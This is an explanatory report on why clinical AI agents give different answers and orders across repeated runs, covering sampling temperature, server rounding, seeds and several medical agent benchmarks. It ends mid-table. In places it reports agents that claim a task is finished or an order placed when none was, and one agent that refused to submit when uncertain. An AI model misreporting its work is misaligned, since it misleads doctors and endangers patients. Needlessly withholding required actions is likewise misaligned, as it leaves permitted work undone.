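An agent may order potassium on one run and omit it on the next, even with the same record, prompt and settings. At temperatures above zero, this happens mainly because the software picks tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but a busy server can still round its calculations differently between runs, which occasionally changes a token. A hospital can often lower the temperature itself, but the rounding depends on the hardware and software that run the model, which usually belong to a supplier.

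### What temperature does to a close decision

Before the software picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

Here yᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, one that starts an order and one that ends the task, and their scores differ by d. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the top gives the probability of the likelier token:

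P(likelier) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the software chooses between two tokens, the probability of each depends only on d/T, the gap between their scores divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. If the gap is 1, the software picks the likelier token 73% of the time at temperature 1, 81% at 0.7 and 97% at 0.3.

| Gap between the scores | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.3 |
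|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 81% | 97% |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 helps most in the middle row. With a gap of 3 there was little to fix, and with a gap of 0.1 the choice is still close to a coin toss. An agent makes many choices in one task. If four of them had a gap of 1, it would pick the likelier option all four times in 42% of runs at temperature 0.7 and 87% at 0.3. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the highest-scoring token.

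Many systems also use nucleus sampling, or top-p. The software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and picks from what remains. If p is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it drops only the last. This stops the model from choosing one of the thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, but it can leave both options available in a close decision. In the two-token example at temperature 0.7, the more likely token has a probability of 81%, which is below 90%, so the software keeps both. At 0.3 the more likely token has 97%, and if the software applies the temperature first, the other can never appear.

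A lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, but that token may not lead to the most likely decision. Suppose that at temperature 1 the agent begins its reply with "The" in 40% of runs, "I'll" in 35% and "Ordering" in 25%. After "The" it describes the potassium result and stops. After "I'll" or "Ordering" it places both orders, so it complies in 60% of runs. If each opening word still leads to the same actions at temperature 0.3, the agent complies in 46% of runs. At temperature zero it always begins with "The", so it makes the same decision every time and never complies.

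### How one token redirects an answer

Because each token depends on the text before it, a single punctuation mark can determine whether an agent acts. Suppose the agent has written "The potassium is 3.1, which is slightly low". If it writes a comma next, it will probably continue with "so I will order a replacement". If it writes a full stop, it may end the task there without ordering one.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which a model answered the same question differently in two runs at temperature zero. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software chose the most probable token each time, so the two answers diverged from that point.

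Repeated runs of the same prompt have more chances to diverge when the answer is long. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated runs of five models and found that longer outputs correlated with less agreement, both in the text and in the final answer. Harder questions may explain the correlation by making answers both longer and less stable. Still, it is a reason for caution with agents that write pages of reasoning before they act.

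When the same prompt produces different texts, the difference is often unimportant. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so comparing the texts would show a difference here even though the facts agree.

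### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

Atil and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times on each of eight reasoning and exam tasks, with the temperature set to zero and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, accuracy still differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Individual answers varied more. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half the questions. It answered 88% of the questions correctly at least once and 44% correctly every time. On simple navigation puzzles, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions.

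All the models in the main experiment ran on other companies' servers, so the team could only speculate about why the same prompt gave different decisions. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines, without the usual methods for speeding it up, its output was the same every time.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and a tiny difference in the total can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher.

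The order of the additions changes because servers process requests together in batches. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores that work in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum alone. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the results. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. In principle, whether the agent orders potassium for one patient could therefore depend on how many requests other wards are sending.

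Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads, a common explanation that Thinking Machines rejects. Thinking Machines argues that the calculations a model normally uses to generate text contain no sums whose order depends on which core finishes first. If the server processes exactly the same batch twice, it gets exactly the same numbers. Yuan's team deliberately varied the batch size and the type and number of GPUs, so its results fit either explanation.

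In those tests, the team ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format, BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations on a set of 30 competition problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points there, so a few changed answers can shift accuracy considerably. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point, even though more than 90% of the model's responses diverged somewhere. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% diverged. A hospital that runs a model on one fixed machine would not see the effect of changing GPUs, but a cloud customer might, without being told that the GPUs had changed.

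### Clinical prompts on a shared server

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether other users' requests affect responses to clinical prompts. Before examining whether agents repeat their orders, they measured the *noise floor*, which is how much the output varies when the agent's input and settings stay the same. They ran two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on one consumer GPU. One prompt asked for a treatment choice, another for the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, and a third for a laboratory value from a note. They sent each prompt 20 times under each of three settings: greedy decoding with a fixed seed, greedy decoding without one, and random sampling.

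When the server handled one request at a time, greedy decoding returned the same text in all 20 attempts for each of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and greedy setting. With sampling, the two open-ended prompts produced between 14 and 20 different texts in 20 attempts. The laboratory value prompt produced only one text with one model and three with the other, since there are few ways to write a number.

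The team then repeated the greedy runs while sending one to three unrelated requests at the same time. Four of the 12 combinations varied, two for each model, and fixing the seed did not prevent it. Qwen gave three different texts for the urgent-action prompt, and Llama gave two or three for the treatment prompt. The laboratory value never changed. This fits Thinking Machines' account well, because the GPU had many parallel cores in both conditions and only the batch differed.

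The wording varied, but the action stayed the same. The paper shows this in detail only for the urgent-action prompt, where all three texts named the same action but gave different kinds of shock (a dangerous failure of circulation) as the reason. This hardly matters for a single answer, but an agent that continued from there might treat a different cause at its next step, which makes agreement on the first action less reassuring.

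Twenty attempts can also miss rare differences. If a text diverged 8 times in 1,000, as in the Feynman test, 20 attempts would show no difference about 85% of the time, so the eight combinations that never varied may still be unstable. Still, the experiment suggests that traffic causes much less variation than sampling does on these models. A hospital that runs its agent at 0.7 should lower the temperature before trying to reduce variation from server traffic.

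### Making a server repeatable

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, but this wastes much of the hardware's capacity. In Bellibatlu's setup, four requests took 8.3 seconds together and 21.9 seconds one after another. Several methods now allow batching with repeatable results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones and introduces another, ReproFuse.

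| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Use the same order of additions whatever the batch size | Slower, and different types of GPU can still disagree |
| LayerCast | Stores the model in 16-bit numbers but calculates in 32-bit | Slower, and makes changes rare without ruling them out |
| LLM-42 | Generates text at full speed, checks it against a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if they differ | Works only within one type of GPU |
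| ReproFuse | Calculates in 32-bit numbers, in an order that depends only on the size of the problem | Fixes most of the arithmetic, but not every part of the model |

The kernels in the first row are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU. With Thinking Machines' version, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with these kernels. LayerCast, which Yuan's team developed, reduced the share of diverging responses to below 3.4%. ReproFuse gave identical results on three types of GPU for the calculations it covers. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but may still be slower than an ordinary server.

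Repeatability helps a hospital investigate an error, because engineers can rerun the case and reproduce it, but it does not make the agent more likely to comply with guidelines. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that not every model call has to be repeatable, and distinguishes variation in the model's output from variation in the process that uses that output. On this view, two differently worded notes are harmless if the potassium orders are the same, so a hospital could reserve the slower methods for the steps that determine an order.

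Apparent randomness can also come from a changed prompt. Cooper's team found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. This change alone accounted for differences of up to 37.6% in how many prompts led to diverging answers. Hospital software often adds dates and times to prompts. Testers should save the full text sent to the model, because it can change even when the doctor's request stays the same.

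Running a model on a different computer can change its answers as much as rewording the prompt. D'Amario and colleagues reran four small medical models at temperature zero on a second computer, with the same prompt and the same model software. The models changed their answers to between 25% and 55% of the 91 questions, while their accuracy moved by no more than about 4 points. The researchers attribute this to different versions of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. But the two computers also had different GPUs, so either or both differences could have caused the changes.

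The best of these models, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, chose the same option on 60% of questions after the change of computer, and on 64% after the small syntax change described earlier. Rounding differences have nothing to do with the patient or the writer, yet they changed the answers about as often as rewording did. This supports the conjecture that many unstable answers are close calls. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests after moving an agent to new hardware, even if the average score looks unchanged.

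### Temperature and diagnosis

The clearest medical evidence on temperature comes from a pilot study by Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*. They gave GPT-4o four emergency cases from a teaching curriculum and asked for three diagnoses, with the most likely first. At each of five temperatures, they ran each case 250 times with the physical examination findings and 250 times without them, for 10,000 runs in total. The table shows the share of runs in which the first diagnosis was correct at three of the five temperatures.

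| Case | With examination: 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Without examination: 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Myxoedema coma (severe thyroid failure) | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection) | 100% | 99.6% | 88.8% | 100% | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| Ascending cholangitis (a bile duct infection) | 100% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

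Average accuracy with the examination findings fell from 100% at temperature zero to 89.4% at temperature 1.0. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that low temperatures are preferable where reliability matters. That is sensible when the model's most likely diagnosis is right, as it was in all four cases.

The results were less encouraging without the examination findings. At temperature zero, GPT-4o put the wrong diagnosis first in all 250 runs of the thyroid case, though it always listed the right one second or third. At temperature 1.0, it put the right diagnosis first in 9.2% of runs but left it off the list in 17.2%. The lower temperature thus made the model's ranking more consistent, including its mistake. These changes barely show in the average accuracy across the four cases without examination findings, which was 50% at temperature zero and 48% at 1.0.

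The average number of different diagnoses listed per case also rose, from 4.5 at temperature zero to 26.25 at 1.0. If GPT-4o had given the same answer every time, it would have named exactly three, so it varied somewhat even at zero. The higher figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every diagnosis that appeared at least once among 750 entries, and a doctor who asked once would see only three of them.

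With 250 runs per setting, these rates are precise for the four cases tested, but four is too few to generalize to emergency medicine as a whole. The study measured diagnoses rather than actions, and the evidence on rewording suggests that actions may be less stable.

The repeated runs by D'Amario and colleagues cover many more questions, with ten runs each. For all four models in that test, the table gives the number of questions on which the model chose the same option every time, with the number of correct ones in brackets:

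| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 25 (14) | 18 (11) | 14 (10) |
| Diabetica-7B | 29 (13) | 19 (6) | 10 (3) |
| Diabetica-o1 | 9 (5) | 10 (7) | 8 (5) |
| Meditron3-8B | 2 (2) | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature rose, HuatuoGPT's answers became less consistent, but its accuracy stayed about the same at all three settings. Consistency fell more among its wrong answers than its right ones. The number of questions it got wrong every time fell from 11 to 4, and the number it got right every time fell from 14 to 10. The other three models became less accurate at higher temperatures. On 71 of the 91 questions, Meditron3-8B's most common result at a temperature of 1.0 was no usable answer.

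Requiring the same answer in all ten runs is a strict standard, because a model that picks its most likely option 90% of the time will do so in all ten runs on only 35% of questions. Even so, 25 of 91 questions at a temperature of 0.3 is a poor result, and it shows that a low temperature does not make a weak model consistent when its options are nearly tied.

### Repeated runs at default settings

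Doctors who use a commercial chatbot usually don't know its temperature. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested six models through their public websites with default settings. In March and April 2025, they ran each of four short hospital cases five times per model, using a new session each time. Each case called for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give a blood transfusion to a heart failure patient with a borderline blood count. Penn LDI's advice to ask a model more than once is based on this study.

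The models gave the same recommendation all five times in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case. In six, one run differed from the other four, and in the remaining six the runs split three to two. The paper reports consistency "as low as 0.60", which is the lowest possible score, because with two options and five runs the majority is always at least three. Pairwise disagreement averaged 0.25, so two doctors who asked the same model about the same patient would have received opposite advice about a quarter of the time.

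That figure measures inconsistency and probably overstates noncompliance. Landon and colleagues chose cases where guidelines give limited direction and doctors disagree, so both answers may often be permitted. The fourth case comes closest to a guideline test. It concerned *bridging*, which means giving a short-acting blood thinner around a procedure while the patient's usual one is stopped. All six models mentioned or alluded to guidelines that generally advise against bridging with the patient's type of drug. Four followed that advice every time, but Grok 3 recommended bridging in three of five runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in two.

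OpenEvidence, a medical product, was the only model that never changed its recommendation. Its answers were also the most definite, and Landon's team warns that this confident style could hide uncertainty. When experts disagree about a case, giving the same answer five times may reflect a fixed tendency more than good judgement.

Results from cancer care vary even more widely. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies that compared models with tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. In one study of 362 breast cancer patients, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across identical queries. In a head and neck cancer study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent 100% of the time.

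Stability may vary substantially between types of model, as Konzmann and colleagues suggest, but these two results are weak evidence for it because the studies covered different cancers and patients. Differences in temperature could also explain part of the gap. Only 3 of the 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature, and only 9 repeated their queries. For the other 22, readers cannot tell whether a second run would produce the same level of agreement with the tumour board.

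### Why a fixed seed can mislead

A seed is the starting value for the software's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so if the server's computations are repeatable, the agent makes the same choices each time for the same prompt, even at a high temperature.

Testing with one fixed seed can make an unstable agent look stable. Suppose an agent places the potassium orders in 80% of runs at temperature 0.7. A tester who runs it 20 times with the same seed has an 80% chance of seeing 20 successes and a 20% chance of seeing 20 failures. Even if all 20 succeed, one run in five will fail when the agent treats patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe such runs as one draw repeated. The 20 runs contain only as much information as one, so an interval that treats them as independent would be far too narrow.

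The tester should therefore use a different seed for each run and record it. The tester can then measure how often the agent fails, and engineers may be able to reproduce a particular failure from its recorded seed, although rounding on a shared server can still change the result. Jarrett and colleagues list their inability to set GPT-4o's seed as a limitation, but it did not harm their measurement of variation, because with one fixed seed all 250 runs per setting could have given the same answer.

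A test at temperature zero also cannot predict how an agent will behave at 0.7, because greedy decoding follows a single path through the model's possible answers. Bellibatlu's team avoided zero in their main experiment because it would have shown no variation on their server. They found that orders varied more at 0.7 than at 0.05.

### When the tester cannot set the temperature

Some models do not let users choose a temperature. Rabanser and colleagues could not set one for the reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Yet *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit with 60 invented dilemmas, reports running GPT-5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 three times per case at temperature zero. The rules may differ between versions of a model or between the services that provide it, so the tester has to check the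 documentation for the exact model and service that the hospital will use.

Another useful check is whether the temperature setting has any effect, since software may accept a value and ignore it. One way to test this is to send an open-ended clinical prompt 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at a high one. In the noise-floor experiment, greedy decoding gave at most three different texts, even with other traffic on the server, while sampling gave at least 14. If both temperatures produce about the same number of different texts, the setting probably isn't working. A request for a single laboratory value would be useless for this test because the answer barely varies at any temperature.

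If the temperature is fixed or hidden, the tester can still measure compliance by repeating runs at the default setting, which the hospital will use. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend that research in general average several sampled runs and report error bars, if the budget allows. Reporting "temperature: provider default, not adjustable", with the model version and the date, is more useful than leaving the setting out.

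If the agent omits the potassium in one run out of ten, testers outside the company cannot tell whether sampling or the server caused it. Spreading the runs over busy and quiet hours at least keeps the result from depending on one level of traffic. The provider may also change the default without notice. A hospital can check for such changes by rerunning a small, fixed set of cases every week, including some close decisions, because cases with obvious answers will look stable under almost any setting.

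## Agents that place orders and work in health records

An agent that works in a health record can fail at more steps than a model that only answers questions, because it must also find the data and place the order. In the most detailed experiment so far, a small model ran each task five times with the same setup, and its orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. Much stronger agents were also inconsistent on longer tasks. On one benchmark, the best agent solved 28% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 19% on all three attempts. On another, the figures were 46% and 28%. None of these studies varied the wording of the request, so nobody yet knows how stable a clinical agent's orders are when both wording and sampling temperature change.

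### The potassium case, step by step

The potassium case comes from MedAgentBench, which has ten types of task. Five can require the agent to write to the record. The agent sends its requests and orders as text commands. Each order is a block of structured text that follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that commercial record systems also use. The agent must send medication orders to one address, or *endpoint*, and test orders to another.

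| Step | Correct action for the patient at 3.1 | How another run could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search the record | Request the patient's potassium results | Uses the wrong test code and gets nothing back |
| Read the value | Take the latest result, 3.1 | Takes an older result, 3.8 |
| Apply the rule | 3.1 is below 3.5, so 40 mEq and a repeat test | Miscalculates the dose as 4 mEq |
| Write the orders | Submit a medication order and a test order | Leaves out a bracket, or uses the wrong endpoint |
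| Report completion | State what it ordered and finish | Reports an order that it never placed |

An early mistake can make every later step look correct. If an agent mistakenly reads 3.8 and orders nothing, it has followed the protocol correctly but with the wrong number. Its explanation will be coherent, so a doctor would have to open the record to find the error.

Agents can also fail when writing the order. Ye and colleagues note that an agent can plan correctly and still send a malformed command, and that small changes in the prompt or its format can alter how it uses its tools. The record system can fail too. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected six kinds of tool failure into clinical tasks. On tasks they had solved without these faults, agents then failed in 32% to 68% of evaluations, depending on the model configuration. Testing an agent on a simulated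 record system that always responds properly may therefore make it look more stable than it would be in a hospital.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes 21 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

0.99^21 = 0.81

The same agent would complete the five steps of the potassium case 95% of the time. To complete 95% of 21-step tasks, it would have to fail at no more than about one step in 400. Twenty-one steps is a realistic length because people needed that many on average for the tasks in χ-Bench, a benchmark of healthcare paperwork described below.

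Real agents do not fit this formula well, because they can notice and correct mistakes. If the agent caught half its errors, its chance of completing the 21 steps would rise from 81% to 90%. Extra steps can also be checks. In PhysicianBench, another benchmark described below, GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task and solved 46% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 16 calls and solved 29%. GPT-5.5 should have done worse if each extra call only added a chance to fail.

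Failures also cluster in particular tasks. An agent with an 81% chance of success on every task would solve a task three times in a row 53% of the time. An agent that always solved 81% of the tasks and never solved the rest would do so 81% of the time. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two, and the difference matters because a hospital could avoid giving the second agent the tasks it cannot do.

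### Five runs, five different orders

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues reran MedAgentBench tasks and compared the orders as well as the scores. They used the first ten tasks from each of the five types that can involve writing to the record. In one type, the agent records an observation such as blood pressure, and in another it places a referral. In the other three, the order depends on a laboratory result. The agent orders magnesium if magnesium is low, potassium and a follow-up test if potassium is low, or a repeat test if the last result is over a year old.

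Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. The prompt, the record and every other input stayed the same across each set of five runs.

The team's measures are easiest to see with an invented set of five runs for the patient at 3.1:

| Run | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
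| 1 | Ordered 40 mEq but no repeat test | Fail |
| 2 | Ordered 4 mEq and a repeat test | Fail |
| 3 | Placed no order | Fail |
| 4 | Ordered 40 mEq and a repeat test, but sent both to an endpoint that rejects them | Fail |
| 5 | Ordered 400 mEq and a repeat test | Fail |

*Order-set divergence* means the runs did not all produce the same set of orders, with the same contents and endpoints. A run without orders counts as an empty set. An *omission split* means at least one run placed an order and at least one placed none, as in run 3. The other two measures compare only the runs that ordered something. *Endpoint divergence* means those runs sent their orders to different endpoints, as in run 4. *Clinical-content divergence* means they differed in a code, recorded value, drug or dose, as in runs 2 and 5.

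The team calculated these divergences only for *ordering groups*, which are sets of five runs on one task where at least one run placed an order, because a task on which the agent never orders anything cannot show any of them. The table gives the number of groups that showed each kind.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering groups | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
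| Order-set divergence | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Omission split | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Endpoint divergence | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical-content divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pairwise disagreement in orders | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Runs that passed the benchmark | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

With Llama at temperature 0.7, all 43 ordering groups diverged. The definition partly explains this, since a group counts as divergent if even one of its five runs differs, and adding runs can only raise the count. Pairwise disagreement, which does not have this problem, was 0.78, meaning that two runs of the same task produced different orders 78% of the time.

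### Why the orders changed

Some of the differences were technical. The models sometimes sent a test order to the server's general address instead of the endpoint for test orders. When the researchers sent an identical order to both addresses on the benchmark's own server, the test-order endpoint created the order and the general address rejected it.

MedAgentBench does not carry out orders, because resetting the server takes about 90 seconds. It checks only that the software can read the text of the order, then reports to the agent that the order succeeded, so the agent would not have known about its mistake. A real server would have returned an error, and the agent might have tried again. Some of the endpoint failures could therefore disappear in a hospital, although an error message would not help an agent that repeats the same mistake. In three referral tasks, Qwen placed the order on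 four runs, but on the fifth it wrote an order that the software could not read and made the same mistake when it retried.

Most of Llama's omissions were silent. In the 26 groups with an omission split, the agent placed no order in 72 runs. In 61 of these, it declared the task finished, as it did for the second doctor in the invented potassium case. Another seven ended with a malformed command, and four ran out of turns. However, placing no order is sometimes correct in the three task types that depend on a laboratory result, and the study did not separate missing orders from unnecessary ones.

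The differences in clinical content are harder to dismiss as technical. In 28 of Llama's 43 groups, runs that placed orders differed in what they ordered or recorded. The code differed in 23 groups, a recorded value in 18, the medication in 5 and the dose in 3, and some groups differed in more than one of these. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number), another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and a third entered 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of magnesium and another recorded an observation instead.

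When runs of the same task diverged, they usually did so at the first command. This happened in 129 of the 162 groups whose runs took different paths, counted across the four combinations of model and temperature. A different first command can still lead to the same order, so this only indicates where to investigate. Still, it suggests that small models can diverge before errors have had a chance to build up.

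### What the score hid

At temperature 0.7, Llama's orders differed across the five runs in 43 groups, but MedAgentBench scored all five runs the same in 22 of them. Qwen's orders differed in ten groups, and the five scores matched within every one. A hospital that reran the benchmark and compared only the scores would have concluded that the agents behaved consistently on these tasks.

Across both models and temperatures, there were 38 groups in which the orders differed between runs but the verdict did not. In 36 of these, every run failed. In the other two, every run passed, and the orders differed only in the label beside an identical code, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral". Apart from these differences in wording, the score missed only differences in how the runs failed.

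This still matters because some failures are much more dangerous than others. In the invented example, the benchmark would score 4 mEq and 400 mEq the same, although 4 mEq is too little to do much good and 400 mEq could kill the patient. Engineers would look for an arithmetic error if the agent always ordered 4 mEq, but correcting the arithmetic for one case might not solve the problem if the dose varied from run to run.

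The potassium tasks show another way a score can mislead. Qwen never ordered potassium, but it passed 46% of these runs at temperature 0.05 and 40% at 0.7 because the patients in the runs it passed did not need any. Llama also ordered none at 0.05. At 0.7, it placed orders in seven of the ten potassium groups, all seven diverged, and none of its runs passed. Someone choosing by pass rate would pick Qwen, which would have left every patient with low potassium untreated.

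### What the rerun experiment does not show

The experiment shows that orders can change when the input stays the same, but its rates should not be applied to better agents. Both models were small, compressed to four bits per parameter, and failed most of their runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that their evidence shows only weak agents failing in different ways, because in no group of runs did the agent pass every run while changing its orders. Whether a strong agent would vary its orders while passing every run, for example by choosing different acceptable drugs, remains untested.

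Many of the failures also came from the agent's design, which required the models to build each command by hand. A second version of MedAgentBench provides ready-made tools, and GPT-4.1 succeeded on 91% of tasks with it. This success rate does not show whether the same 9% of tasks fail every time.

Higher precision did not solve the problem. When the team reran Qwen at temperature 0.7 with eight bits per parameter, all ten groups that had diverged before diverged again. Endpoint divergence fell from eight of those groups to none, but omission splits rose from four to all ten, so a hospital that switched to the more precise version to fix misdirected orders would have had missing orders instead.

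The effect of temperature is fairly convincing for these two models. Llama placed orders on many more tasks at 0.7, which gave it more chances to diverge, but the effect remained among the 20 tasks where it ordered at both temperatures. Ten of those became divergent at 0.7, and none became consistent. However, the tasks come from only five types, and tasks of the same type tend to fail together. When the researchers treated each type as a single observation, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

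A protocol may permit more than one order, so runs can diverge and still comply. A test of compliance stability should first check whether each run's orders are among the permitted actions, then use the four measures to determine how the noncompliant runs went wrong.

### Stronger agents on longer tasks

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests more capable models on harder work and carries out the orders they place. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. An agent might have to find old test results, work out a patient's risk, prescribe a drug and write a note. The records come from real Stanford patients, with identifying details removed or altered. Software checks the record afterwards for the right orders, and a model grades much of the reasoning and documentation. A run succeeds only if it passes every checkpoint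 for the task.

Twelve models attempted each task three times at their providers' default temperatures. GPT-5.5 solved an average of 46.3% of tasks per attempt and solved 28.0% in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% and 18.0%. Liu and colleagues' online leaderboard also lists these two models first and second.

The published averages for GPT-5.5 fit only one breakdown, in which the model solved 28 tasks in all three attempts, 21 in two, 13 in one and 38 in none. About a third of the tasks therefore had mixed results, and two attempts at the same task ended differently about 23% of the time. In this breakdown, the model solved 62% of tasks at least once, but the paper reports that it would solve 57.4% at least once in three attempts. The lower figure matches a formula that can count the same run more than once.

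When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, the most common reason was that the agent had written the correct action in its note but never created the order, as in the potassium case. A doctor who read only the note could assume that the agent had placed the order. Failed actions made up 19% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints and 17% of Opus's. Faulty reasoning made up 43% of GPT-5.5's and 50% of Opus's. In those cases, the agent more often left out a detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, than reached an outright wrong conclusion, which was rare.

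*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the administrative side of American healthcare. Its 75 tasks are split evenly among asking an insurer to approve a treatment, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and contacting patients and planning their care. The agent has 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents, which includes medical guidelines and insurance rules. It must pass both a set of fixed checks and a review by a model acting as judge.

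The best of the 30 combinations of model and agent software was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's agent program. It solved 28.0% of tasks on an average attempt and 18.7% on all three. If every task had been equally hard, with a 28% chance of success, it would have solved only about 2% on all three. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and the kind of task made a large difference:

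| Type of task (25 each) | Solved at least once in three attempts | Solved on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting approval | 6 | 3 |
| Reviewing requests | 11 | 10 |
| Managing a patient's care | 12 | 1 |

On reviews, the agent's results were almost perfectly repeatable, and it failed more than half of the reviews on every attempt. In care management, it could solve nearly half the tasks but solved almost none of them reliably. The care management tasks include a conversation with a simulated patient, which can go differently on each attempt, so the patient may account for some of the variation. An average over all 75 tasks would hide that the agent needs more knowledge or skill in reviews and more stability in care management.

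The overall score also depends on which model judges the runs. The original judge was a Claude model. When GLM-5.2 judged the same runs, the score of the best agent, Opus, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%, so Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from 7.1 percentage points to 0.9. The benchmark also lacks a strong human baseline on the full set of tasks, so it is unclear how often trained staff would pass all the checks.

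Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed runs by cause. Faulty clinical reasoning caused 35%, and in 23% the agent never took a required final action. In another 13%, it misread a rule, such as a criterion for approving treatment. Misreading a rule is the most direct failure to comply with written policy, but omitting a required action is also noncompliance, even if the agent understood the rule.

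Access to the rules helped only on some tasks. Removing the part of the handbook that describes each job cut GPT-5.5's success rate at reviewing requests from 32% to 17%. On requests for approval, removing both that part and the medical library worked slightly better than removing either one alone. According to the paper, this is because an agent with only part of the handbook kept checking and refused to submit when it was uncertain. Giving an agent a protocol therefore does not guarantee that the agent will act on it.

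Both benchmarks tested models from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may well solve many more of the tasks, but a higher average would not show that their results are stable. GPT-5.5 solved more PhysicianBench tasks than any other model tested, yet it also had the most tasks with mixed results among the top three models.

### Repeated audits and predictions

In other repeated-run tests, agents have access to health records but are not asked to place orders. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has agents audit past care. For example, an agent may have to decide whether, according to a published guideline, an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent searches the patient's record and a library of policies, then answers "yes", "no", "cannot tell" because the record lacks the data, or "cannot tell" because the data are medically ambiguous.

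Five systems attempted 148 of the cases three times each:

| Model | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Same wrong verdict all three times | Verdict varied |
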